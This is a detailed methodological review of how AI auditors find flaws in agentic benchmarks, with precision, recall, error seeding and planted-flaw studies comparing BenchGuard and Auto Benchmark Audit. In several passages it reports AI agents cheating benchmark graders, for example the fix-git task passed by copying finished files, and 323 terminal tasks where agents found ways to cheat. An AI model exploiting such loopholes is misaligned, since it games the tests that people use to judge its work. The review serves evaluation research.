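If 40 of an auditor's 100 findings are real, and a refuter keeps 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones, then 36 real and 12 false findings remain. Precision rises from 40% to 75%, but four real flaws are lost. Precision would not improve if the refuter kept real and false findings at the same rate. A refuter cannot raise recall, because it only removes findings. It is also less useful if it misreads tasks in the same way as the auditor, which is a risk when both use the same model.

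The refuter in the audit of Agents' Last Exam discarded most of the auditor's findings. When a refuter discards that many, someone should check a sample of the discarded findings to see whether any describe real flaws.

A refuter that argues without testing anything can accept a false finding or reject a true one. In a task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, an agent must list sources for 20 AI models, preferring official ones. ABA reported that for one model the grader accepts only a GitHub address belonging to a private individual. The finding cites the relevant files and seems persuasive, but a human reviewer rejected it. Wang and colleagues don't give the reviewer's reason, so it is hard to tell whether ABA or the reviewer was right. Submitting an official address for that model would at least show whether the grader rejects it.

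### Audits before release

Benchmark developers can run these audits while building the tasks. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, describes such a process in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). The new benchmark has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. The grader checks an average of about 27 points per task and gives partial credit, so there are many places in each task where a flaw could occur.

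Every task goes through three stages. First, a coding agent writes tests that implement the scoring rules and try out the expected solutions. Then two people independently complete the task to check that it is possible and that the scoring covers the important steps. Finally, several leading AI agents attempt it, and the developers study the trajectories for solutions that the task's author didn't foresee. The developers revise the task if any stage reveals a disagreement, and remove it if it remains ambiguous or impossible.

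The developers also look for false passes and false fails. To find false passes, they have coding agents write adversarial tests, and they read trajectories for signs that an agent earned credit through a loophole. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route could pass. To find false fails, they look for correct solutions that lose points over harmless details such as formatting.

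The human stage is probably the most important for finding false fails. The coding agent works from the same scoring rules that may be wrong, but people who solve the task themselves can produce a correct solution that the rules don't allow for. The AI agents are less likely to produce one, because the best of them fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks in the published results. Their attempts are more useful for finding loopholes and undeserved partial credit.

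### Costs and blind spots

On BIXBench, BenchGuard cost between 1 and 12 cents per task with a single model and 29 cents with all five. ABA's static audits cost more, averaging about 60 cents per task over six benchmarks, because the auditor reads more files and takes more steps. At that rate, auditing a 500-task benchmark costs about $300. The pipeline that replays graders has no model fees, but it requires extra code for each benchmark (196 lines for τ-bench).

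Human work costs far more. Tu and colleagues sorted the BIXBench findings that didn't match a known flaw in less than an hour, but determining whether each finding is real or repairing the task takes much longer. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If the mean is similar, two people each completing all 108 tasks would need roughly 350 hours in total, not counting repairs. Auditing trajectories or score patterns also requires data from earlier agent runs, which can be expensive to produce if nobody has published it.

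An auditor that only reads files can't confirm that software installs, that a website still works or that a test gives the same result twice. BenchGuard also skips binary files and sees only a description of the input data, so it can miss errors in the data. An auditor has to know or work out the right answer to notice that a reference answer is wrong. ABA did this for a question in the image benchmark MMMU-Pro about an *Annunciation* that Fra Angelico painted for a convent in Florence. The reference answer is that he painted it for a royal palace. A wrong answer about an obscure dataset would be much harder to catch.

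Running code can prove that a grader accepts or rejects an attempt, but it can't establish what an ambiguous instruction means, so a person still has to judge whether the attempt was correct.

Trajectories contain only the problems that past agents ran into. If no agent has tried a loophole, the logs won't show it.

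## Known-flaw checks: measuring what an auditor finds and misses

Researchers usually test an AI auditor by having experts judge a sample of its findings. Wang and colleagues, for example, reviewed 56 major findings from Auto Benchmark Audit and fully confirmed 73% of them. Such a review measures precision but can't measure recall, because the reviewers only see flaws that the auditor reported.

Having experts check the flaws an auditor reports shows how many of them are real, but not how many flaws the auditor missed. If experts confirm 15 of 20 reported flaws, the auditor could have found nearly all of the benchmark's flaws (15 of 16) or only a tenth of them (15 of 150).

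In a known-flaw check, an examiner gives an auditor tasks whose flaws the examiner already knows, without revealing the flaws, and counts how many the auditor reports and how many it misses.

### Recall, precision and false flags

Let *TP* be the number of flawed tasks that the auditor flags and *FN* the number of flawed tasks that it misses. Let *FP* be the number of sound tasks that it flags and *TN* the number of sound tasks that it leaves alone. Then

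$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false-flag rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Recall depends only on how the auditor treats flawed tasks, and the false-flag rate only on how it treats sound ones. Precision also depends on how common flaws are, and its formula has the same form as the one for a refuter. With recall *r*, false-flag rate *f* and a share $\pi$ of flawed tasks, it is

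$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take an auditor with a recall of 80% and a false-flag rate of 10%, and give it two benchmarks of 100 tasks each:

| | 20 flawed tasks | 5 flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Sound tasks flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |

The auditor is equally good on both benchmarks, but more than two thirds of its flags on the cleaner one are false. So a precision of 67% on an old, messy benchmark doesn't predict how much time experts will waste on false flags in a new, already repaired one. The examiner needs the false-flag rate to predict that, and measuring it requires sound tasks as controls. Without controls, an auditor that flags every task looks perfect, because its recall is 100%.

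Accuracy, the share of all tasks that an auditor classifies correctly, can hide the same problem. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an agent that judges the quality of automatically built programming tasks and agrees with human labels 78.72% of the time. If about 21% of the labelled tasks were bad, an agent that approved every task would agree with the labels about as often.

The two rates also make it possible to estimate how many tasks are really flawed from the share *q* that an auditor flags:

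$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Auto Benchmark Audit reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks it examined. If its recall were 80% and its false-flag rate 10%, about 22% of the tasks would actually have major flaws. With the same recall and a false-flag rate of 20%, under 10% would. These rates are invented, but they show how much the estimated share of flawed tasks depends on how often the auditor flags sound ones.

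Sound tasks to use as controls are hard to find. Domain experts revised 17 of the 50 questions in BIXBench Verified-50, but Tu and colleagues found what look like serious contradictions in five of the other 33. One question asks about a jackdaw, but its reference answer seems to be for a zebra finch. In another task, the grader strips the minus sign from answers. An examiner who used these tasks as controls would penalise an auditor for correctly flagging them. Control tasks should at least pass the five basic grader checks, and someone should read every flag on a control before counting it as false.

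### Where known flaws come from

The easiest source of known flaws is the auditor's own earlier work. Tu and colleagues measured BenchGuard's recall on ScienceAgentBench against 12 flaws that their audits had found and the benchmark's creators had confirmed. They warn that this is a set of confirmed discoveries, not an independent measure of recall. If the benchmark had 24 flaws and the auditor could detect only those 12, a second audit that found 11 of them would appear to have 92% recall, but its true recall would be 46%. *TestJack* (2026), which checks whether agents' passing solutions are really correct, has a similar limitation because its recall and precision figures measure agreement with its own more thorough audit. Testing a different auditor on such a set is not directly circular, but it will still overstate that auditor's recall if its model tends to notice the same flaws as the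 original auditor.

Revisions by independent experts avoid this problem. The best-known example is the set of 17 revised BIXBench questions, whose revisions Tu and colleagues split into 24 separate flaws. They say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard. However, four of BenchGuard's six authors list an affiliation with Phylo, the company that published the revised questions, so the separation isn't complete.

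The revisions also cover a narrow range of flaws. By Tu and colleagues' classification, 21 of the 24 address omissions in the instruction and three address errors in the reference solution. None addresses a flaw in a grader or an environment, so an auditor could find all 24 and still be unable to recognise a weak test. Some of the revisions may not correct a flaw. In one, the experts told agents to give a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the judging model already accepted both.

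Experts can list more flaws if they look for every one instead of only fixing those that bother them. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), people checked 80 automatically generated websites on which agents practise, including the links between pages, the databases and the tasks. They labelled 1,286 defects, or about 16 per website. This is a large set for measuring recall, but defects in unreviewed, generated websites are probably easier to spot than those left in a benchmark after human review.

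Flaws that a benchmark's maintainers have chosen to fix are arguably the most realistic test of an auditor. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed repairs to 22 tasks for their own reasons, without seeing the audit by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues set aside four routine repairs, such as changes to computing resources, and split the other 18 into 21 flaws. They rank such fixes above any test set made for research, because the maintainers had a practical stake in being right. But maintainers' fixes probably address few false passes, since people rarely investigate a success. AI audits can also influence which tasks people repair. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro after reviews that included AI audits, so their changes are only partly independent of what AI systems notice.

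Later models may learn a published correction in training. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged the two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had described in February 2026 as examples of unfair tests. Wang and colleagues report that the auditor didn't search the web or fetch the projects' histories for these tasks. This rules out looking up the answer during the audit, but the auditor used a model released in April 2026, which may have been trained on OpenAI's post or earlier complaints about the same tests.

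The examiner can plant new flaws instead of using published corrections. No model has read about these flaws, and the examiner knows exactly where they are. But a model can still spot a planted flaw by remembering the original task. If the examiner deletes a sentence from a well-known SWE-bench issue, a model that has memorised the issue may notice the gap. Memorisation would help it much less with an unfamiliar task.

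| Source | Independence from the auditor | Realism | Completeness | Has the model read the corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's earlier findings | None | High | Lacks everything the auditor missed | Unlikely before publication |
| Expert revisions | High, if no AI audit guided the experts | High, apart from needless changes | Depends on how hard the experts looked | Possible after publication |
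| Maintainers' fixes | Usually high | Highest | Low, especially for false passes | Possible, since fixes are often public |
| Planted flaws | Full | Depends on who plants them | Full for planted flaws, unknown for any others | No, but it may remember the original task |

The sources have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Planted flaws can cover the kinds that maintainers rarely fix, and a comparison with flaws that maintainers fixed can show whether the planted ones were too easy to find.

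### Error seeding

Planting faults to measure a checker is an old practice in software and hardware testing, as Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, points out. One version, called error seeding, uses the planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If a tester finds *s* of *S* planted flaws and also finds *n* real ones, and the two are equally easy to find, then the total number of real flaws is roughly

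$$N \approx n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

Suppose an auditor finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones. It found 75% of the planted flaws, so it probably found about 75% of the real ones too. That suggests there are about 40 real flaws, 10 of which the auditor missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some fish and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

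The estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. If the auditor finds 15 of only 20 planted flaws, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, which puts the number of real flaws between 34 and 56. The count of real flaws the auditor found, *n*, must also include only confirmed ones, or false alarms will inflate it.

The assumption that an auditor finds real and planted flaws at the same rate is doubtful. If the auditor finds 75% of the planted flaws but only half of the real ones, there are 60 real flaws and it has missed 30 of them, not the estimated 10. There is good reason to expect an underestimate, because a published benchmark's authors and reviewers have already missed the real flaws that remain, whereas nobody has filtered out the obvious planted ones. The error could go the other way if the planted flaws are very subtle, since some real flaws are as obvious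 as a wrong file name.

Xue cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which found a correlation between how well tests detect mutants and how well they detect real faults. This supports using planted flaws to compare auditors, but it isn't enough for error seeding, because the correlation would still be perfect if an auditor found twice as many planted flaws as real ones in every benchmark.

One can test the assumption by running an auditor on planted flaws and on independently discovered real flaws of the same kinds. Reliably detecting a difference between 75% and 50% recall would require nearly 60 flaws in each group, more than twice the 24 from BIXBench.

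Estimating each kind of flaw separately also helps. Suppose the auditor in the example found all 10 planted contradictions but only 5 of 10 planted weak tests, and its 30 real findings were 10 contradictions and 20 weak tests. The separate estimates are 10 contradictions and 40 weak tests, for a total of 50. The pooled estimate of 40 was too low because the auditor is worse at finding weak tests, which are the more common flaw.

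AI researchers have already used planted flaws to test AI reviewers. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT to train and test models that criticise code. Two studies from 2026 used planted flaws to test AI auditors of agents' logs and medical prediction models. Their results don't carry over directly to benchmark tasks, but both ran into problems that a planted-flaw study of benchmarks would also face.

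### Planted flaws in financial agents' logs

Xue planted flaws in logs of AI agents that traded in a simulated market or used software tools. Two language models, deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5, then had to find the steps that broke stated rules.

The answer key in the first version of the test was wrong. One rule limited a single holding to 35% of the portfolio, and another required the log to record any difference between what the agent intended to hold and what the system approved. In some tasks, Xue planted an approved holding above the limit and also changed the agent's intention, which was intended as a distraction. This created an unrecorded difference between the intended and approved amounts, so the log broke both rules, but the key listed only the first violation. Auditors that reported the second lost points for a false alarm, and Xue initially took these apparent false alarms as a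 sign that the auditors preferred an innocent explanation for the first violation.

The prompts also told the auditors that one record or one step was faulty, which may have encouraged them to stop after finding one flaw. In tasks with two flaws, the auditors named exactly one of them in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of log. Because of the hint in the prompt, this result doesn't establish that auditors generally stop looking after they find something.

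Xue therefore built 100 new sets of three matching logs, one with no flaws, one with one flaw and one with two. Two separately written programs checked which rules each log broke, and Xue used a log only if the result matched the key exactly. The new prompt said there might be no flaws, one or several.

| | deepseek-v4-pro | glm-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named both planted flaws | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
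| Named both and reported nothing else | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Reported a flaw in a sound log | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Precision over all findings | 15% | 20% |

With the better prompt, only glm-5 usually named just one of the two flaws. Deepseek-v4-pro reported a flaw in nearly every sound log, so its flags are almost no help in telling whether a log is faulty, even though it seems much better on the first row alone.

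The auditors also tended to miss a flaw more often when it appeared alongside another. Recall for the same violation fell in five of the six combinations of auditor and log type, with a median drop of about 27 percentage points, although only three of the drops were statistically clear. For glm-5 on the tool logs, recall fell from 100% to 47.5%. Benchmark tasks often have several flaws, as did five of the 17 revised BIXBench tasks, so an examiner who plants a single flaw in each task may overestimate recall.

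Recall depends even more on what the auditor knows about the flaws. When Xue named the relevant rule in the prompt for the older tasks, recall for the violation rose from 30% to 83% for deepseek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% for glm-5. An auditor of a real benchmark isn't told which rule to check. It can have a list of common flaws, as BenchGuard does, but the examiner shouldn't write that list after deciding which flaws to plant.

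### Planted flaws in medical prediction models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. The auditor could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

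GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. There were only 24 flawed models, however, and the three runs on each model always gave the same result. Liu and Yang correct for this with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of runs per model and $\rho$ the correlation between runs on the same model. With perfect agreement, $\rho$ is 1 and the 72 runs count as 24. The 95% interval for recall is then 80% to 99%. For a benchmark auditor, too, planting more flaws is usually more informative than running the audit again on the same ones.

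The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. The factor's original effect was 0.29 on the models' risk scale, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors. The 96% recall therefore partly reflects how large Liu and Yang made the flaws. They also required each reversed factor to have a noticeable effect in the original model, after one randomly chosen factor turned out to have almost none. Flaws planted in benchmark tasks need a similar check, because deleting a sentence from an instruction does no harm if the agent can find the same information elsewhere.

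A simple script found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its reports failed Liu and Yang's check. The comparison favours the script, since its authors knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the prompt also told GPT-6 Astra about the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find other kinds. A simple script would be a useful baseline for benchmark audits too, because planted flaws are a poor test of a language model if most of them can be found by a program that checks whether every file named in an instruction exists.

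The eight original models served as controls, and GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them. It listed more problems per run on these models (17.3) than on the flawed ones (10.0). Overall, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed. They looked at the failures afterwards and found that most described something the model really did, but the effect was too small to pass or concerned only some patients. For 15% of the checkable reports, they found no trace of the reported problem.

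A false-flag rate can therefore mix up two faults. An auditor may invent problems, which makes it unreliable, or report real but trivial ones, which makes it tiresome. Benchmark auditors are likely to report trivial problems too, because almost every instruction leaves something out. Ranking the findings can help. GPT-6 Astra put the planted flaw at the top of its list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, so an expert who read only the first item would have missed the flaw in only one of those runs. On the sound models, though, the first item passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs.

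Liu and Yang also took care to hide the planted flaws. Before the first run, they noticed that an error message from the auditor's tool could reveal the layer of code that added the flaw. They removed the leak, saved all 1,219 tool calls from the main runs and checked them for attempts to look inside the tool. In a benchmark task, an auditor could spot a planted flaw from a file's date, a version history or a comment that no longer matches the code.

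### Deciding whether a finding matches a known flaw

Liu and Yang's auditor had to report problems in a fixed format, so a program could decide whether it had found the planted flaw. If the flaw affected a group of patients, the patients shared by the reported group and the real one had to make up at least half of all patients in the two groups combined. Benchmark auditors, however, describe their findings in ordinary prose, which someone has to interpret.

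In the vuls task, the known flaw is that the instruction doesn't tell the agent to drop ".app" from the substitute name. A finding clearly matches this flaw if it mentions the missing rule. A finding that the instruction is "vague about unreadable names" identifies the right part of the instruction but might not lead to the right repair. An examiner who counts this vaguer finding as a match will report higher recall than one who doesn't.

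Tu and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to decide whether an auditor's finding matches a known flaw. It labels each pairing of a finding with a known flaw as aligned if a single fix would resolve both, partial if the finding only identifies the right area, and unrelated otherwise. They prompt it to choose the more generous label when in doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash was also one of the five auditors.

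Tu and colleagues then repeated the matching on the same findings with two other models as judges. For the five auditors combined, Gemini 3.0 Flash found exact matches for 20 of the 24 BIXBench flaws (83% recall), GPT-5.4 for 19 (79%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 17 (71%). They checked the exact matches behind the 83% by hand and found no mistakes, which suggests that the stricter judges missed some. This check couldn't reveal matches that Gemini 3.0 Flash had missed.

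Counting partial matches brings the judges into closer agreement, at 23 or 24 flaws, but makes the test much easier. As an auditor, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a recall of 46% when only exact matches counted and 96% when partial matches counted too. It also reported the most findings, and each extra finding gives a generous judge another chance to see a match. If an irrelevant finding had a 10% chance of counting as a partial match, an auditor that made five of them on a flawed task would get credit 41% of the time. An examiner could measure these false matches by adding invented flaws to the answer key and counting how often the judge matches a finding to one of them.

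Precision and recall also depend on how the examiner counts reports and flaws. Suppose an auditor makes four reports, of which three describe the same real flaw and one is false. Its precision is 75% if the examiner counts every report, but 50% if the examiner merges the duplicates. Recall depends on how the examiner divides the known flaws, since a task with three omissions can count as one flaw or as three.

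If the answer key is incomplete, a real flaw that isn't on it counts as a false finding. For this reason, Tu and colleagues avoid the word "precision" and report how often findings agree with the experts' revisions. Measuring precision requires someone to judge the unmatched findings as well.

For flaws in graders, running code can replace some of this judgement. The examiner has both the sound grader and the version with the planted flaw, and can ask the auditor for an attempt that the flawed grader scores incorrectly. If the two graders score that attempt differently, the auditor has found the planted flaw, however it words its report. The method works less well for flaws in instructions, where someone still has to decide what a competent reader would infer.

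### Planted flaws in agentic benchmarks

A brief search of preprints found no study that plants flaws in agentic benchmark tasks and counts how many an AI auditor finds, though such a study may exist. The closest is a small check in *Veritas*, in which Zhang and colleagues gave their AI auditor one grader they had written to be correct and one with a planted flaw. The auditor reported nothing in the first and found the flaw in the second. This is a sensible check that the auditor works at all, but one flaw is too few to estimate how many it misses, since an auditor that finds only half of all flaws would still find a single planted one half the time.

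Other researchers have planted flaws in agentic tasks for different purposes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* used flawed graders to test executable checks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists several benchmarks, including ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, whose builders know by design what counts as cheating in their environments. Running an AI auditor on these environments would be a cheap way to measure how well it finds loopholes. The same source describes a set of 323 terminal tasks, out of 1,968 attacked, in which AI agents found real ways to cheat. These loopholes are realistic, but because AI agents discovered them, the set leaves out any that AI systems tend to miss.

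It would be fairly easy to plant realistic flaws in instructions by undoing existing repairs. For example, Dan and colleagues added the missing ".app" rule to the vuls task, and deleting it would restore a flaw that human authors made. The repaired task would serve as the matching control. For graders, an auditor could examine the copies from which Zhang and colleagues deleted individual checks, and their test attempts would confirm that each deletion changes a verdict.

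About 60 planted flaws would be enough to measure a recall near 80% to within 10 percentage points. Measuring recall separately for omissions, weak tests and wrong answers would take about 60 of each. Ideally, the examiner would use unpublished tasks, because a model trained on SWE-Bench Pro V2 might have memorized the sentence that the examiner deleted.

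## How AI auditors have performed on known flaws

Researchers have tested both BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) against known flaws. In the most informative test of BenchGuard, Tu and colleagues had five language models audit the 50 tasks of BIXBench Verified-50, giving them the task files but no record of any agent's work. They then compared the models' findings with the 24 flaws that domain experts had corrected in 17 of the tasks.

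| Auditing model | Findings | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches (of 24) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | 23 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | 21 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | 19 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | 14 | $3.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | 14 | $2.31 |
| All five pooled | 383 | 20 | 23 | $14.38 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on its own, with an exact recall of 54.2%. The pool reached 83.3%.

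When partial matches count, the three models with the most findings also have the highest recall, in the same order. *CrossAudit* (2026), which tested two auditors on 43 known defects in a collection of scientific work, also notes that recall rises with the number of findings. Exact recall is the better measure here because it follows the number of findings much less closely.

With so few flaws, the figures are imprecise. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

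$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured recall, *n* is the number of known flaws, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 13 of 24 flaws, the interval runs from 35% to 72%, and for 20 of 24 it runs from 64% to 93%. Even the gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance. The formula also treats the flaws as independent, but some come from the same task, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

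### What five models add to one

The pool's advantage comes largely from flaws that only one or two models noticed. At least two models exactly matched 15 of the flaws, including 11 that at least three matched, and only one model matched each of another five. A majority vote would therefore find fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 does alone. Agreement between models may be a sensible way to decide which findings to read first, but discarding the rest would miss real flaws.

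The models also tend to miss the same flaws. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that all five would miss a flaw would be

$$\frac{11}{24} \times \frac{12}{24} \times \frac{13}{24} \times \frac{15}{24} \times \frac{16}{24} \approx 5\%$$

or about one flaw in 24. They missed four.

Someone has to read the pool's 383 findings. The pool produced 317 more findings than Opus 4.6 and caught seven more flaws, or about 45 extra findings per extra flaw. Many of the extra findings are duplicates, so merging those first would save some of the reading.

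The published percentages work out to 51 findings that exactly matched a known flaw, 60 that partly matched one, and 272 that matched nothing. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 as follows:

| Kind of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about the grading, with no demonstrated effect on a score | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for details of the environment or data that the agent already gets | 44 |
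| Valid clarification that doesn't affect the grade | 44 |
| Strong contradiction that could change the answer | 24 |

About 20% of all findings pointed to a known or probable flaw, counting the exact matches and the strong contradictions. The share rises to 35% if partial matches are included. Most of the remaining findings are trivial or debatable rather than invented, but they still take time to read.

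The number of findings is also a weak guide to which tasks are flawed. The 33 tasks that the experts had left unchanged received about 220 of the 383 findings, or nearly seven per task, compared with nearly ten per revised task. These totals aren't enough to calculate a false-flag rate, because they don't show how many of the 33 tasks received at least one finding.

Pooling may not be necessary. Tu and colleagues turned their method into instructions for coding agents, which can look through a benchmark's files themselves. With these instructions, OpenAI's Codex exactly matched 20 of the 24 flaws, as many as the pool, while Anthropic's Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code did better, matching 10 of 12 flaws to Codex's 7. The comparison covers only recall, so Codex may have equalled the pool by reporting far more suspected flaws than a single model usually does.

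### What the models missed and what the experts missed

Every model entirely missed one of the four flaws that the pool failed to match exactly. The question's term "frequency ratio" for strain 287 could mean the amount of that strain relative to another strain, or its share of the total. If two strains are equally common, the first reading gives 1 and the second gives 0.5. The experts specified the share. The question had two other known flaws, so the miss fits Xue's finding that auditors more often overlook a flaw when it appears alongside others, though one case is weak evidence.

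Two of the partial matches are less worrying. One is the needless request for a decimal rather than a percentage, where the models arguably had nothing to find. The other is a question about "KEGG enrichment", which tests whether certain genes are concentrated in particular biological pathways. The question didn't specify which of two common methods to use. The models noted that something was unclear but didn't identify the choice of method as the problem.

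The experts may also have missed flaws. The 24 strong contradictions come from five tasks that the experts had left unchanged, including the jackdaw question with an answer for a zebra finch. Another task is to find genes that pass a statistical significance threshold, but the reference solution selects them only by the size of the change. Tu and colleagues describe the problems in these five tasks as possible inconsistencies, and the benchmark's maintainers have not confirmed them.

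Five models produced these 24 findings about five tasks, so most models probably reported most of the contradictions. Their findings overlapped much less on the flaws that the experts had corrected. This makes sense because a model can find a contradiction by comparing two files, but noticing an ambiguous term requires knowledge of the two ways specialists use it. AI auditors therefore seem most useful for checking consistency, while subject experts remain important for finding omissions that depend on a field's conventions.

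There is less evidence outside these two scientific benchmarks. Tu and colleagues had Codex audit 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents reconstruct computer programs. Codex reported 114 likely flaws in 45 tasks, mostly in the environment or configuration. The maintainers confirmed some of them but have not published a full verdict, so the audit's recall and precision are unknown.

### BenchGuard on flaws it found itself

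On ScienceAgentBench, Opus 4.6 exactly matched 10 of 12 known flaws, and each of the other four models matched seven. Together, the five models matched 11. The five audits of all 102 tasks cost $22.72.

The interval for 10 of 12 is wide, at 55% to 95%, and accounts only for chance, not for the fact that BenchGuard's own audits produced the list of flaws.

One of the 12 shows how this affects the scores. In task 78, the reference solution has a problem with contaminated test data. When Tu and colleagues gave the models an agent's program as well as the task files, Opus 4.6 identified the problem and the other four missed it entirely. Without Opus 4.6, the flaw would probably not be on the list, and the other models' measured recall would be higher. A flaw that all five models missed could not lower any model's recall.

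### ABA and the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2

The repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers chose themselves are a more independent test. Wang and colleagues ran ABA in trajectory mode and compared its findings with 21 flaws taken from those repairs. ABA exactly matched 14 flaws (66.7%, 95% interval 45–83%), or 17 counting partial matches (81.0%, 95% interval 60–92%).

One of the 21 doesn't belong on the list. In a task about removing scripts from web pages, the tests download attack examples from GitHub while they run. ABA reported this, but according to the entry, the maintainers' repair didn't address it. Excluding this entry lowers the exact score slightly, to 13 of 20. It is also unclear which model ran the audits, because the results table lists Claude Opus 4.6 but the paper's appendix lists Opus 4.7 for every audit.

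ABA's success depended heavily on the kind of flaw:

| Location of the flaw | Flaws | Exact matches | Partial matches | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Grader | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

It exactly matched nine of ten flaws in instructions but only five of eleven elsewhere. With so few flaws, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on the BIXBench results for graders and environments, which the experts' list doesn't cover.

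ABA missed one flaw in an instruction, in a task about speeding up a database query. The instruction didn't forbid changing the database, but the grader rejected any attempt that had changed it. ABA's other three misses were a loophole and two graders that were too strict. One of these graders rejected software built with a valid alternative tool, and the other used a version of a library that couldn't load some models made with the same library.

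That loophole was in a task called fix-git, in which the agent must find lost changes to a website in the project's history and merge them back. The finished files were also in a folder the agent could read. The tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying the finished files into place without merging anything.

### A separate audit with Claude Opus 4.5

An independent researcher found the fix-git loophole using an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher gave the model the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each Terminal-Bench 2 task and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. Fix-git got a 2, the lowest rating of any task.

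Opus 4.5 may have found the loophole that ABA missed because they were asked different questions. The researcher asked Opus 4.5 specifically about the tests' coverage, while ABA's instructions mostly describe correct work that fails. Trajectories don't help an auditor find a loophole unless an agent used it. If this explanation is right, running two audits with different questions could be more useful than repeating the same audit with a newer model.

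Before this audit, Terminal-Bench 2 tasks had already received an average of three hours of human review each, and an AI agent had looked for ways to cheat. Opus 4.5 still rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. The researcher considered ten of these to have real problems, judged two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three. Precision was therefore between 67% and 87%, depending on the three undecided tasks. The researcher thought the tasks with higher ratings were generally fine, but recall could not be measured without a list of known flaws.

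In one of the confirmed cases, the reference solution broke the task's rules. The agent has to write a pattern that recognises valid internet addresses, in which numbers may not have leading zeros. The reference pattern accepted two-digit numbers with a leading zero, such as 01, and none of the tests included such a number.

Both false alarms came from misreading the task. In a chess task, Opus 4.5 reported that the tests left out unusual cases, but the tests did cover them, in a way that was hard to see. In a task about extracting moves from a video, it objected that the tests required only 90% accuracy, but the instruction states that threshold.

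The video task did have another flaw, because it relied on a live YouTube video that could disappear. The maintainers replaced the link with a stored copy. ABA had reported this problem. An examiner who counts flagged tasks would credit Opus 4.5 for the video task, even though the model's only reported complaint about it was wrong. Matching each finding to a specific flaw avoids this error.

The researcher also found that OpenAI's content filter blocked one task, whose instruction mentions stealing a neural network's weights, before the model could start. The resulting failure doesn't measure the model's ability to do the task. The filter might also block an auditor that runs on the same service, so an audit should record a refusal separately instead of counting the task as free of flaws.

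### Comparing the two auditors

Wang and colleagues also ran ABA on BenchGuard's two sets of flaws, using Claude Opus 4.6 and the same judge for matching findings.

| Auditor | Flaws | Exact matches | 95% interval | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, Opus 4.6 | BIXBench | 13 of 24 | 35–72% | 19 |
| ABA, Opus 4.6 | BIXBench | 15 of 24 | 43–79% | 19 |
| BenchGuard, Opus 4.6 | ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 | 55–95% | 11 |
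| ABA, Opus 4.6 | ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 | 55–95% | 11 |

ABA's lead over BenchGuard, two flaws out of 24, is no basis for choosing ABA. On the revised BIXBench tasks, 50% of ABA's findings exactly matched a known flaw, against 38.7% of BenchGuard's, but ABA made only 28 findings and BenchGuard 31. Even the larger test in *CrossAudit*, with 43 flaws, couldn't show which auditor was better. Its auditors differed by three flaws, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2 to 8.

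The tie on ScienceAgentBench is even less informative, because ABA used Opus 4.6, one of the models whose audits had produced the list.

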